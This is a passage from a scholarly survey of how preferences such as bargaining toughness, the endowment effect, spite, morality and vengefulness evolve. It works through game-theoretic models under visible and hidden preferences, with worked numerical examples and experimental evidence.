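
3/10 + q/3 − √(9 + 80q)/15.

This is 1/10 when the seller owns everything. It falls to about 0.024 when the buyer owns a quarter, and to zero when each owns half. Someone who exaggerates the good's value gets a better price if they end up selling, but pays too much if they end up buying. With equal shares, both outcomes are equally likely, so a bias in either direction gives no advantage. The good then always goes to whoever values it more, with no subsidy.

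Few goods have two equal owners, but the law sometimes divides a claim in other ways. A landowner may have a right to compensation for a neighbour's pollution but no right to stop it, and two parties may be unsure which of them a court would favour. Heifetz, Segev and Talley suggest that these weaker rights also make bargainers less tough. They cite experiments by Jeffrey Rachlinski and Forest Jourden in which people seemed less attached to what they owned when the law protected it only with damages. The formula covers only shared ownership, so extending it to damages and legal uncertainty is an analogy.

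### The endowment effect as evolved toughness

People often demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect, and toughness might explain it. In *Learning to Like What You Have*, Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2003) model two people who each own one unit of a different good and can barter. A balanced mix of the two goods gives the highest material payoff, but each person may also place an extra value e on every unit they keep of the good they started with. The traders divide the goods by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their subjective gains from trade.

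An owner's extra liking for their own good makes walking away more attractive to them, so the other side has to offer better terms. It also makes the owner keep too much of the good. Huck and colleagues prove that when the extra liking is small enough, the benefit to the owner outweighs the harm, whatever the partner's preferences.

For example, suppose the material payoff is the square root of the amount of one good plus the square root of the amount of the other. Two traders with no endowment effect split both goods evenly, and each has a payoff of about 1.414. If one trader has an extra liking of 0.2 for the good they start with, that trader keeps about 60% of it, gets 47% of the other good, and has a payoff of about 1.461, while the partner's payoff is 1.359. If both have the same liking, each keeps about 63% of their own good and has a payoff of 1.401. As in the double auction, the bias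 raises the payoff of the trader who has it but lowers the pair's total.

Here the traders always reach a deal, and the inefficiency is that they exchange too little. Huck and colleagues show that, under payoff-monotone dynamics, negative endowment effects die out and some positive ones survive, provided the initial population includes people with no endowment effect. They couldn't show in general that the population settles on a particular strength of endowment effect.

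Their result also depends on the assumption that the traders' starting goods form the threat point, meaning what each side has as long as there is no deal. In bargaining with alternating offers, a fallback that a trader can take only by leaving doesn't affect the split unless it is better than the deal on offer, so being attached to it would often gain the owner nothing. Huck and colleagues reply that hunters and gatherers could go on eating what they had while they haggled, which seems reasonable for food but less so for a car.

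The two models also differ on when the bias should appear. In Heifetz, Segev and Talley's model, toughness is a mood that people enter when they bargain and leave when they face a fixed price. Huck and colleagues describe a lasting preference that people would also reveal in an ordinary market. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to half of a group of students and asked everyone at which prices they would trade, explaining that a random draw would set the actual price. Nobody could gain by holding out, yet the median selling price was $5.75 and the median buying price $2.25, which favours a lasting preference over a passing mood.

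In another of their experiments, some students could choose between a mug and cash without owning the mug. The median value was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for these choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Nearly all the bias was on the sellers' side, whereas the double auction model predicts equal biases. When they repeated the experiment with price tags on the mugs, the values were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers, so the buyers' bias was larger than before but still much smaller than the sellers'.

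Kahneman and colleagues also had 35 pairs of students bargain face to face. The first item was a ticket that one student could redeem for $3 and the other for $5, and 29 pairs traded it. The second was a chocolate bar. If ownership made no difference, about half of the pairs should have traded it, but only seven did. The students could strike a bargain when the experimenters fixed the values, but they traded less often than expected when the value was a matter of taste, as both models would predict.

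These results don't show that the bias evolved because opponents could see it. Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2017), in *The Endowment Effect as Blessing*, point out that both explanations require biases to be visible, and offer an explanation that doesn't. In their model, two people consider swapping goods, and each knows the quality of only their own. People are more willing to part with poor goods, but some traders overlook this and expect to receive a good of average quality. This mistake, a form of the winner's curse, makes them trade too much. An endowment effect makes them trade less, so the two biases can cancel out.

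Suppose that goods are worth between 1 and 3 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 20% more to the other person. A trader who understands the situation should swap any good worth up to 1.5. One who expects the other good to be of average quality would swap anything worth up to 2.4, but an endowment effect that makes a good worth 1.5 seem worth 2.4 would bring that limit back down to 1.5. A trader with both biases then earns as much as a trader with neither, even if other traders can't see the biases. Even if the biases also do some harm outside barter, they can last a long time when people inherit traits separately, because children who inherit only one of them do badly.

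All three explanations must account for evidence from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) gave 91 Hadza adults one of two similar items and offered to swap it for the other, first with packets of biscuits and then with lighters. In isolated camps, people swapped 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if ownership made no difference. In camps with regular contact with tourists and markets, they swapped only 25% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that genetic selection long ago fixed in all humans a bias towards keeping what they own, which is a problem for any account based on prehistoric barter.

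Selection through imitation fits the Hadza results better, since people might pick up toughness where bargaining rewards it. The isolated Hadza share nearly all their food and own little more than they can carry, so they have few chances to gain by bargaining hard. But Apicella and colleagues couldn't tell which part of contact with outsiders made the difference, and they didn't test whether the Hadza who valued their possessions more got better deals.

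## Why efficient outcomes win when preferences are visible

The models of spite and toughness let only one kind of bias vary, and excluding all other preferences allowed some poor outcomes to be stable. In the effort game with k = 1 and b = −1, for example, the stable degree of spite leaves everyone earning less than they could. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, let mutants have any preference. They found that when players can see each other's preferences, only outcomes that are efficient in a narrow sense can be stable.

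### Letting any preference compete

Their model uses a symmetric game, in which both players have the same actions and face the same material payoffs. A player's type is a list of numbers showing how much the player likes each possible outcome. A game with three actions has nine outcomes, so a type consists of nine numbers, which can take any values. A player may enjoy losing, want to match whatever the other player does, or not care which outcome occurs. Players see each other's types before they choose, and play a Nash equilibrium.

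The stability test has three steps:

1. Check that all types already in the population earn the same average material payoff.
2. Let a small group with any other preference enter. Incumbents go on treating each other as before, and anyone who meets a newcomer plays some equilibrium given the two players' preferences.
3. Check that the newcomers earn no more than any incumbent type, in every such equilibrium, whenever the group is small enough.

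Newcomers may do as well as the incumbents, because another type can always behave exactly as an incumbent does. The test therefore shows which outcomes can last, but often not which preferences will support them.

A strategy is efficient, in Dekel and colleagues' sense, if no other strategy earns more when both players use it. Its payoff can be well below the best the two could do. Suppose two people each earn 2 if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. If both must use the same strategy, they do best by each tossing a coin, which earns each of them 1 on average. The efficient payoff is therefore 1, even though both could earn 2. The definition suits a model in which two members of the same type have no way of deciding who takes which role.

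### The secret handshake

The case against inefficient outcomes goes back to Robson's *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990), which dealt with strategies rather than preferences. In its mechanism, known as the secret handshake, a mutant carries a signal that doesn't lower its payoff and checks whether its opponent carries it too. The mutant plays something better with opponents who carry the signal and does what everyone else does with those who don't. The mutant can destroy any evolutionarily stable strategy that has a lower payoff than another one.

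In Dekel and colleagues' model a visible preference takes the place of the signal. Suppose everyone has the same type and earns v, while the efficient payoff is v*, which is higher. Now let in a few people who are indifferent among all outcomes. Since any action is a best reply for them, one equilibrium has them copy the incumbents when they meet incumbents and play the efficient strategy when they meet each other. If their share of the population is q, they earn

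(1 − q)v + qv*,

while the incumbents still earn v. The newcomers are ahead however few they are.

The incumbents can see that they are facing a newcomer, so the handshake isn't secret. Herold and Kuzmics (2009) explain in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* that it works anyway because the incumbents care only about outcomes. They have no reason to change what they do if a newcomer behaves like an incumbent.

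The same reasoning shows that newcomers can invade the spiteful population in the effort game. Its members each put in 3/8 and earn 3/32. Newcomers who put in 3/8 against them and 1/4 against each other earn 1/8 from their own kind, so at 1% of the population they average 0.0941 against the incumbents' 0.0938. Newcomers with a fixed weight could not do this. Two full altruists, with a weight of 1, would also put in 1/4 each, but an altruist who meets a spiteful incumbent puts in no effort and earns nothing. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticizes the earlier models in general for restricting preferences in a way that shuts out the secret handshake.

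If the population has several types, the newcomers can copy different incumbents in different matches. Dekel and colleagues prove that in a stable population both players earn the efficient payoff in every match between incumbents, not just on average.

### When an efficient outcome is safe

An efficient outcome is guaranteed to be stable if it is also a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who switches to anything else earns less. Efficiency alone doesn't guarantee stability. Suppose the incumbents like their efficient strategy so much that they use it whatever the opponent does. A mutant that does anything else against them earns less in nearly every match, because nearly everyone it meets is an incumbent. The incumbents may also earn less when they meet this mutant, but they seldom meet it.

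The remaining mutants use the incumbents' strategy against incumbents. They earn the same as incumbents in those matches, so they could get ahead only by earning more against each other. But no strategy earns more than the efficient one when both players use it.

### A demand game with three demands

Both arguments apply to a small version of the demand game in which each player asks for 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of a pie. Any leftover goes to waste. A player's material payoff is:

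| Own demand | Opponent demands 1/3 | Opponent demands 1/2 | Opponent demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose half of the population always demands 1/3 of the pie and the other half always demands 2/3. The modest half get 1/3 from everyone. The greedy half get 2/3 from modest opponents and nothing from each other, so they also average 1/3. On average, a third of the pie goes to waste.

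A small number of people who demand 1/2 from everyone can't spread in this population. They get 1/2 from modest opponents and nothing from greedy ones, so they average 1/4. If the rest stayed evenly split between modest and greedy types, they would need to make up more than a third of the population to earn more than the modest type.

Newcomers who recognise each other don't have this problem. Against incumbents they can copy the population, demanding 1/3 half the time and 2/3 half the time, which earns both sides 1/3 on average. When two newcomers meet, each gets 1/2. If newcomers are 1% of the population, they average 0.335 and incumbents average 0.333. Because the incumbents' types are visible, newcomers could do better still by demanding 2/3 from the modest and 1/3 from the greedy. This would earn them 1/2 on average against incumbents, even if they couldn't recognise each other.

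A population in which everyone insists on 1/2 of the pie is stable. A newcomer can get at most 1/2 from an incumbent, and only by demanding 1/2. Two newcomers of the same type can't average more than 1/2 from each other either, because they are splitting one pie.

These incumbents are stubborn in the full sense, and their insistence on 1/2 keeps the greedy newcomer out. People who care only about their own share and happen to split the pie evenly also earn 1/2 each, but a newcomer visibly committed to demanding 2/3 would get it from every one of them, since their best reply is to demand 1/3. Someone who insists on 1/2 would demand it anyway, giving up the available 1/3 and leaving both with nothing.

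Commitment to 2/3 can therefore spread through a soft population, but it can't become universal, because two people committed to 2/3 get nothing from each other. Nor can it settle into an even mix with modest demands, because the handshake breaks up the mix. Stubbornness can last only if it supports an efficient division. It needn't be generous. A population of people who hold out for 1/2 would still be stable if they demanded 2/3 from anyone willing to settle for 1/3.

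### Cooperating only with a certain cooperator

An efficient outcome can be stable even if it isn't an equilibrium for people who care only about material payoffs. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and someone who defects on a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Defection pays more whatever the other player does, but mutual cooperation is efficient.

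Dekel and colleagues find that only one type of player can sustain mutual cooperation. This type is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if the opponent is certain to cooperate, and prefers to defect if there is any chance that the opponent will defect.

A type that likes returning cooperation will still cooperate with someone who does so only, say, 90% of the time. A mutant who cooperates exactly that often earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1 from the incumbents, more than the 3 they earn from each other, and so can invade. The incumbents can prevent this only if they are just barely willing to cooperate with someone who is sure to cooperate. If they prefer to defect against such a partner, they can't sustain cooperation with each other.

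The surviving type defects against any mutant who defects even occasionally, so such a mutant earns at most 1. A mutant who always cooperates earns at most 3. As in the demand game, cooperation lasts among people who would rather lose a deal than be exploited even slightly. The result also seems fragile, because the type has to be exactly indifferent at one point, and a slightly stronger taste for cooperation would let exploiters invade.

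### Games in which nothing is stable

Some games have no stable outcome. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) describes a family of games in which each player can yield or hold out. In one of these games, each player gets 10 if both yield and nothing if both hold out. If only one yields, that player gets 8 and the other gets 14.

The efficient strategy is to yield with probability 11/12, which earns each player about 10.08 when both use it. But people will randomise only if they are indifferent between yielding and holding out. So when they meet a newcomer who also yields with probability 11/12, they are just as willing to yield every time, and if they do, the newcomer earns about 10.33. Because every equilibrium counts in the test, the efficient outcome fails it. Every inefficient outcome also fails, because of the handshake.

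Tu and Juang report that games in this family have a stable outcome only if the player who yields and the player who holds out get the same amount. In that case, an opponent's switch from randomising to always yielding doesn't change what the newcomer earns.

Stability also depends on how many new types arrive at once. Tu and Juang (2018) show this in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations* with the game that pays 2 each for choosing different actions. The incumbents want to match their opponents, so they toss a coin and earn 1. A single mutant type can't beat them. If it favours one action, the incumbents match it and it earns less than 1, and against its own kind it can't average more than 1. But two new types can recognise each other and choose different actions, so they earn 2 each when they meet. If each makes up a share q of the population and tosses a coin against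 everyone else, each earns 1 + q on average.

When more types can enter together, a stable outcome must come closer to the best that players could achieve by fully coordinating their actions. The even split in the demand game remains stable under this stricter requirement. Two new types could agree to split the pie 2/3 and 1/3 when they meet, but whatever one gains the other loses, so they can't both do better than the incumbents.

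### Types that treat strangers differently

In Dekel and colleagues' model, people can like or dislike any outcome, but their preferences can't depend on who their opponent is. Herold and Kuzmics changed only this assumption, letting preferences depend on the opponent's type as well as on what the two players do. Laboratory experiments give some reason for the change, since people respond differently to the same offer depending on the intentions they see behind it.

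The handshake then stops working against a type that plays some strategy with its own kind but, on meeting anyone else, wants only to minimize that person's material payoff. Mutants can still do well with each other, but while they are rare, nearly everyone they meet is trying to hurt them.

Such mutants can earn only the minmax payoff, the amount a player can secure even against an opponent who is trying to keep that player's payoff low. Herold and Kuzmics prove that any strategy that earns more than this when both players use it can be stable, provided players nearly always see each other's types. Their result holds under an unusually strict test, in which the incumbents must earn strictly more than every newcomer in every equilibrium, even if many new types enter together.

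In the prisoner's dilemma above, the minmax payoff is 1. Two people who each cooperate with probability c earn 1 + 2c each, so any positive amount of cooperation can be stable. A population whose members cooperate with each other one time in ten, and always defect on outsiders, earns 1.2 each and keeps out mutants who cooperate fully with each other.

In the three-demand game, a player can secure 1/3 by demanding 1/3. A population that randomises equally between demanding 1/3 and 1/2 earns 5/12 per player and wastes a sixth of the pie, but it can still be stable if its members demand 2/3 from every outsider. A population split evenly between demanding 1/3 and demanding 2/3 earns exactly 1/3 per player, so the theorem doesn't show that it is stable.

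Whether visible preferences lead to efficiency therefore depends on which preferences are possible. A much wider range of stubbornness can last once hostility towards outsiders is allowed. Herold and Kuzmics conclude that the approach then predicts almost nothing about how people will play, and that separate societies could easily settle on very different ways of playing the same game. They compare their result to one by Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, who let players choose commitment devices that respond to the opponent's device and also found that almost anything could be an equilibrium.

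They also argue that types that treat everyone alike are vulnerable to slow drift. Suppose newcomers to the population that insists on 1/2 do the same, except that they would give way to one type that doesn't exist yet. They earn exactly what everyone else does, so their share can rise by chance until they have replaced the original population. If the favoured type then appears, it can take 2/3 from everyone. This kind of drift can happen in any game where the highest possible payoff is above the efficient one, which includes the prisoner's dilemma. The hostile types don't drift like this because every newcomer, even one who behaves much as they do, earns strictly less.

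How much weight this deserves depends on how people see preferences. A hostile incumbent has to recognise an outsider even when the outsider behaves impeccably. Herold and Kuzmics reply that models with visible preferences already assume people can recognise those whose preferences differ, as if by sight or smell. That seems a fair reply to Dekel and colleagues, whose handshake also requires newcomers to recognise each other, but it is less convincing if people learn about preferences only by watching behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, at least, incumbents need to know only that an opponent isn't one of them, because they defect against every outsider.

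### Buyers and sellers

In all these games, the two players come from the same population and have the same options, unlike buyers and sellers or employers and employees. Tu and Juang extend Dekel and colleagues' test to games in which each role has its own population and one player is drawn from each. Mutants may enter several populations at once, and their invasion fails if they earn less than the incumbents in at least one population. The reasoning is that if sellers of a new type prosper only because buyers of a new type make sacrifices for them, the sellers lose their advantage once those buyers have died out.

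Efficiency now means Pareto efficiency, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Tu and Juang prove that a stable outcome must be Pareto efficient. This is again because of the handshake, in which a new type of buyer and a new type of seller can copy the incumbents except when they meet each other. With two populations, every Pareto-efficient strict equilibrium is stable.

In the demand game, if sellers demand 2/3 and buyers demand 1/3, the outcome is stable because nobody can gain by switching and nothing is wasted. A buyer who demands 1/2 instead gets nothing from these sellers. A new buyer and a new seller could split the pie evenly when they meet, but the new seller would then earn less than the other sellers. An even split is also stable, as is one that gives buyers 2/3. Selection can therefore remove wasteful stubbornness in both populations without determining which side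 gets the better deal.

The game in which players yield or hold out has no stable outcome in a single population, but it has two when the players come from two separate populations. In each, one population always yields and earns 8, while the other always holds out and earns 14. People can tell from their roles who should give way.

Tu and Juang also apply their test to a game about parental care by Richard Dawkins. A male can be faithful or philander, and a female can be coy or fast, meaning that she mates without a long courtship. The first number in each cell is the male's payoff:

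| | Coy female | Fast female |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful male | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Philandering male | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

If everyone maximises material payoff, the only equilibrium is a mixture in which males earn 2.5 on average and females 1.25. When preferences are visible, it can be stable for males to be faithful and females to be fast, and both then earn 5. The preferences that support this outcome are like the cautious cooperator's. Females are willing to be fast only with a male who is certain to be faithful, so a male who might philander gets a coy partner.

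Interactions among three populations are less predictable, because two mutants can jointly hurt an incumbent. In one of Tu and Juang's examples, any two mutants who meet an incumbent from the third population can make the incumbent lose 7 while keeping their own high payoffs. Mutants enter all three populations, so incumbents in each one sometimes take this loss, and all three mutant types earn more on average than the incumbents in their own population. The mutants displace the original outcome even though it is Pareto efficient and a strict equilibrium.

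In another example, every joint departure from the incumbents' outcome lowers the payoff of every player who departs. The mutants succeed anyway by taking turns. When two of them meet an incumbent, only one departs, and it is a different mutant in each of the three possible pairings. Each mutant therefore gains more over all its matches than it loses. Tu and Juang show that an outcome is safe from such alliances if every group that departs from it lowers its own total payoff, because some members' gains then can't make up for the others' losses.

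## What survives when preferences are hidden

A buyer haggling with a stranger can't see whether the seller is stubborn, and has to go by how sellers usually behave. Similarly, in models of hidden preferences, people know how common each type is in the population, but not which type they are facing. A bias then can't change what a particular opponent does, so it has no commitment effect, but its owner still loses as much as before by acting on it.

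In the spiteful population from the effort game with k = 1 and b = −1, everyone puts in 3/8 and earns about 0.094. If preferences are visible, a newcomer who cares only about their own earnings gets 0.090, because the spiteful opponents expect a low effort and raise their own to 0.4. If preferences are hidden, the opponents don't know they are facing anyone unusual and keep putting in 3/8. The newcomer's best reply is 5/16, which earns about 0.098, so the newcomer can enter.

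Self-interested players earn the most, whatever the mix of types. In a large population with random matching, everyone faces the same average effort m, so a player who puts in x earns x(1 − m − x) on average. Self-interested players choose the x that maximizes this, and anyone whose preferences lead to a different effort earns less.

Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, a discussion paper published in a journal in 2001, prove generally that behaviour in the population as a whole must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Otherwise, some action would earn more against the incumbents than their own behaviour does, and a mutant who liked that action best would use it against everyone. The incumbents couldn't recognise the mutant and would seldom meet one, so they would have little reason to change, and the mutant would earn more than they do.

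A partial converse also holds. If the incumbents' behaviour is a strict equilibrium, a rare mutant who acts differently earns less, because almost everyone it meets is an incumbent. Dekel and colleagues prove both directions for games with finitely many actions (Proposition 5).

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, instead studied how the mix of types changes over time. Under payoff-monotone dynamics, they found that a population of people who care only about their own material payoff recovers from small disturbances in essentially any standard environment, and from large ones in many environments. They assume that the population is divided into many subgroups and that people interact within them. Alger explains that in a small population, a single mutant can change how the incumbents behave, and self-interest may then no longer be stable.

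### Waste that newcomers can't undo

Newcomers who can't recognise each other can't break up an inefficient outcome together, so some very wasteful patterns become stable.

Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 3. A hunter who chooses hare always earns 1, and one who hunts stag alone earns nothing. Hunting stag together is a strict equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare. In a population of hare hunters, someone who loves hunting stag nearly always does it alone and earns almost nothing.

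The split population in the three-demand game, where the modest half demand 1/3 and the greedy half demand 2/3, is similarly stuck. A lone newcomer who demands 1/2 still averages only 1/4, while the incumbents average 1/3, and newcomers can no longer use the secret handshake to get around this.

The population also returns to this split after a disturbance. If the modest share rises to 60%, greedy people average 0.4 while modest people still get 1/3, so the greedy share grows. At 40%, greedy people average only about 0.27, so their share shrinks. The waste therefore continues indefinitely. A population in which everyone demands 1/2 is also stable, but the theory of hidden preferences gives no reason to expect it over the wasteful one.

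### Behaviour that looks selfish

The theorems restrict what people do at a stable outcome. Many different preferences can lead to the same behaviour, so the theorems don't show that hidden preferences make people selfish.

The greedy half of the split population might care only about their own share and demand 2/3 because it gets them as much on average as demanding 1/3, or they might prefer getting nothing to accepting less than 2/3. Both kinds make the same demand and get 1/3 on average, so selection favours neither. Alger calls a preference a "behavioural alike" of self-interest if someone who holds it would be willing to do something that a self-interested person in the same population would also be willing to do. The theorem that self-interest is stable covers only mutants that are not behavioural alikes.

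Some unselfish preferences survive because the people who hold them never have to act on them. In the mini ultimatum game with e = 0.1, a proposer who can't see the responder's type should offer 1 if more than 9/19 of responders (about 47%) would refuse 0.1. Everyone then gets fair offers, so vengeful responders earn the same as those who would accept 0.1, and the vengeful share can drift. Once it falls below 9/19, proposers switch to offering 0.1, each refusal costs the responder 0.1, and the vengeful type dies out.

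If proposers sometimes make unfair offers by mistake, vengeful responders consistently earn slightly less than responders who accept those offers. Ely and Yilankaya find that under weak additional assumptions about the evolutionary process, only perfect equilibria remain, meaning those that survive occasional mistakes. In the mini ultimatum game, this rules out fair offers that depend on a threat to refuse. It does not rule out the greedy demands in the split population, because those are tested in every encounter and earn enough to persist.

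### When like meets like

All of this assumes one large population in which people meet at random. In their survey, Alger and Weibull treat random mixing as essential because under it people with a rare preference almost never meet each other. But people often deal with relatives, neighbours or members of the same church, and may share preferences with them for that reason.

Suppose children copy their preferences from one parent, chosen at random, and then interact with a sibling. A child with a rare new preference got it from one parent, and the sibling copies the same parent half of the time, so the chance that the sibling shares the preference is about 1/2, even if only one person in a million has it. If r is this chance in general, then r = 0 is random matching and r = 1 means that people meet only their own type.

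A rare mutant who plays z in a population that plays x then has an average material payoff of

(1 − r)·w(z, x) + r·w(z, z).

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences can resist every such mutant. The answer is a type that maximises

(1 − κ)·w(x, y) + κ·w(x, x),

where x is the player's own strategy, y is the opponent's, and κ is the degree of morality. The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the player would earn if the other person did the same thing, which resembles Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to act as one does. Alger and Weibull call this type *Homo moralis* and prove that it is stable when κ equals r, again leaving aside behavioural alikes.

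The proof depends on the similarity between the two formulas. When κ equals r, *Homo moralis* maximises the payoff that a rare mutant would get. Incumbents of this type therefore already play the strategy that would be best for a mutant, so anyone who enters with a different one earns less. The incumbents don't need to recognise or punish the newcomer.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, *Homo moralis* cooperates if κ is above 1/3. With r = 1/2, a defector who enters a population of cooperators gets 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is less than the cooperators' 3. Under random matching, the defector would earn almost 4. Güth and Kliemt had found that conditional cooperators can't survive under random matching if types are hidden, because they can't treat cooperators and defectors differently.

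The stable effort in the effort game also changes, to 1/(3 + r) when k = 1 and b = −1. For r = 1/2 this is about 0.286, and everyone earns about 0.122, more than in a self-interested or a spiteful population. Players limit their effort even though they can't see whether others are doing the same.

Moral concern of this kind differs from altruism. In the effort game, altruists who put a weight of r on the other player's payoff would choose the same effort as *Homo moralis*. But suppose that in a stag hunt, such altruists, with r = 1/2, all hunt hare. None of them wants to switch to stag, since that would lower their own payoff from 1 to 0 without helping the other hunter. A mutant who always hunts stag meets another such mutant half the time and averages 1.5, which beats the altruists' 1. *Homo moralis* would already have switched to stag, because it considers what would happen if both hunters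 switched. Alger uses this game to show that *Homo moralis* is the more robust of the two types.

Assortative matching also weakens the wasteful split in the demand game. Suppose every incumbent demands 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. Newcomers who demand 1/2 get (1 − r)/4 + r/2 on average, which exceeds the incumbents' average of 1/3 when r is greater than 1/3.

None of this gives much support to stubbornness. Alger and Weibull (2012), in an earlier version of *Homo Moralis*, remark that the type may reject positive offers in ultimatum games. In the mini ultimatum game, though, someone who makes fair offers has no moral reason to refuse an unfair one, because a person following the same strategy would never make it, and refusing would only forgo e. A strategy of refusing unfair offers loses the type nothing while everyone makes fair ones, but if it actually received an unfair offer, it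 would choose to accept.

Relatives who live together for years may learn each other's preferences, which brings back the commitment effect. Alger reports that the stable weight on a relative's payoff is then below r if actions are strategic substitutes and above r if they are complements. Alger suggests that Arctic whale hunting, which takes teamwork, may have favoured more generosity within families than farming did. This is a conjecture about the distant past, and the theory predicts only the direction of the difference.

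### Choosing a partner

In *Homo Moralis*, r is a feature of the environment. But people can also leave a bad partner and look for a better one, and then who meets whom depends on their preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2025) models this with stable matching. Each pair plays an equilibrium, and a matching is stable if no two people would both gain by leaving their partners and playing some equilibrium together. Preferences may depend on the partner's type, as in Herold and Kuzmics's model.

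Pure concern for efficiency turns out to be too soft. Someone who cares only about the pair's total payoff doesn't mind getting 1/3 of the pie from a partner who insists on 2/3, since nothing goes to waste. Wang and Wu (2026), in a revised version of the paper, find that such people are open to exploitation, while purely selfish people may get stuck in inefficient play. They identify two types that avoid both problems when preferences are visible:

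- A morally constrained selfish person insists on efficient play first and then wants as much as possible for themselves. If two such people each have a partner who leaves them only 1/3, they can leave and split a pie equally.
- A parochial efficient person gets satisfaction only from dealing with their own type, and in those dealings wants the highest total payoff.

Hiding preferences undermines the morally constrained type. Someone of this type who is getting 1/3 may hesitate to leave, because the prospective partner might be a different type who accepts the proposal and then behaves badly. A partner of another type is worth nothing to a parochial person, so they have nothing to lose by leaving and keep looking until they are with their own type. Wang and Wu prove that parochial efficient people earn at least as much on average as any competing type, whatever the two types' shares of the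 population.

The 2025 version makes a similar distinction within homophily, a liking for one's own type. People with weak homophily get extra satisfaction from dealing with their own type but still value dealing with others. Weak homophily can survive if types are visible. If types are hidden, people with this preference have the same reason to hesitate as the morally constrained, and Wang and Wu prove that weak homophily is unstable in a large class of games.

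With hidden types, parochial people who care only about their own payoff are sure to be stable only if every Nash equilibrium of the material game is efficient. The three-demand game fails this condition because it has a wasteful equilibrium in which both players toss a coin between demanding 1/3 and 2/3. So partner choice favours people who are stubborn about whom they deal with but relaxed about how the pie is divided inside the group.

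The result requires that people can switch partners freely, care about a trait they can't see, and form correct beliefs about it from whatever labels people carry. Wang and Wu acknowledge that real partner search involves frictions, and that repeated rematching may never settle into a stable matching. I expect the hesitation that defeats the milder types to matter more in practice, since even a parochial person usually gives something up by switching.

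### Punishers in small, temporary groups

Neither moral nor parochial types punish anyone. Herold (2010), in *Carrot or Stick*, shows that punishment can survive with hidden preferences and random matching if people interact in small groups for a while. He uses a haystack model, named after John Maynard Smith's example of mice that spend the summer in separate haystacks and mix when the farmer clears the field.

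Groups form at random from a very large population. Each has N proposers and N responders, who interact in random pairs. Proposers learn how common each type of responder is in their group, but never an individual responder's type. After some time the groups dissolve, types multiply according to their average payoffs, and new groups form.

The mini ultimatum game is a special case of Herold's punishment game, with an unfair offer as the hostile act and refusal as the punishment. Suppose the unfair offer e is 0.1 and each group has N = 5 responders. Proposers make fair offers if at least three of the responders in their group are vengeful. Otherwise they offer 0.1, and the vengeful responders refuse.

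Within any group, vengeful responders earn the same as the others if offers are fair and 0.1 less if offers are unfair. But they are more likely to be in a group with fair offers, because each one makes fair offers more likely. If exactly two of the other four responders are vengeful, a third vengeful responder brings everyone fair offers and earns 1, whereas a self-interested responder in the same place would earn 0.1.

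If the vengeful make up a share g of all responders, their average advantage is

0.9 × 6g²(1 − g)² − 0.1 × [(1 − g)⁴ + 4g(1 − g)³].

The first part is the gain of 0.9 multiplied by the chance of being the decisive third vengeful responder. The second is what a responder loses by refusing, multiplied by the chance that at most one of the other four is vengeful. The advantage is negative when g is below about 15% and positive above it, so vengeful responders disappear if they start below that threshold and take over the whole population if they start above it. With 20 responders in each group, each one is less likely to be decisive, and the threshold rises to about 34%.

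This is a commitment effect that works through the group's reputation. It is consistent with Ok and Vega-Redondo's model, in which players respond only to the mix of types in the whole population, which no single person can noticeably change. Herold also finds that proposers do best by maximising their own payoff, so only responders benefit from being vengeful.

The threshold leaves open how punishers could become common enough to pass it. In Herold's model, they can do so with the help of rewarders, who give up some of their own payoff to reward cooperation. Rewarders lose almost nothing while hardly anyone cooperates, so they can enter a self-interested population. They can't take it over, because they must give more rewards as cooperation becomes more common, while self-interested responders in the same groups benefit from the cooperation without rewarding it. Punishers lose payoff only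 when others fail to cooperate, so once rewarders have made cooperation common enough, punishers can spread and drive out both other types. Herold proves that this happens from any starting mix containing all the types if punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by a small enough amount and a technical condition on group size and payoffs holds.

A population of punishers isn't necessarily better off. Cooperation raises the total payoff only if the responder gains more than the proposer gives up. In the mini ultimatum game the two amounts are equal, so the threat of refusal just moves 0.9 from proposers to responders.

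The groups must last long enough for proposers to learn how the responders in their group behave. Herold shows that simple trial and error is enough for this, where people mostly repeat whatever has satisfied them best in the past. Preferences must also change slowly, because punishers do worse than others in any group where they have to punish. If people copied their more successful neighbours before the groups dissolved, this disadvantage could outweigh the benefit of being in a better group.

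## Rejecting unfair offers in the ultimatum game

Participants in ultimatum experiments typically bargain with a stranger whose preferences they can't see, so a responder has little hope of gaining later from rejecting a low offer. Responders still reject low offers, and Huck and Oechssler note that they do so even in experiments that carefully rule out any effect on reputation.

### What people offer and refuse

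In the three studies mentioned earlier, responders rejected more than half of offers below a quarter of the sum, and 43% of proposers offered an equal split. Huck and Oechssler take both figures from the economists Harrison and McCabe, who compiled them in 1992.

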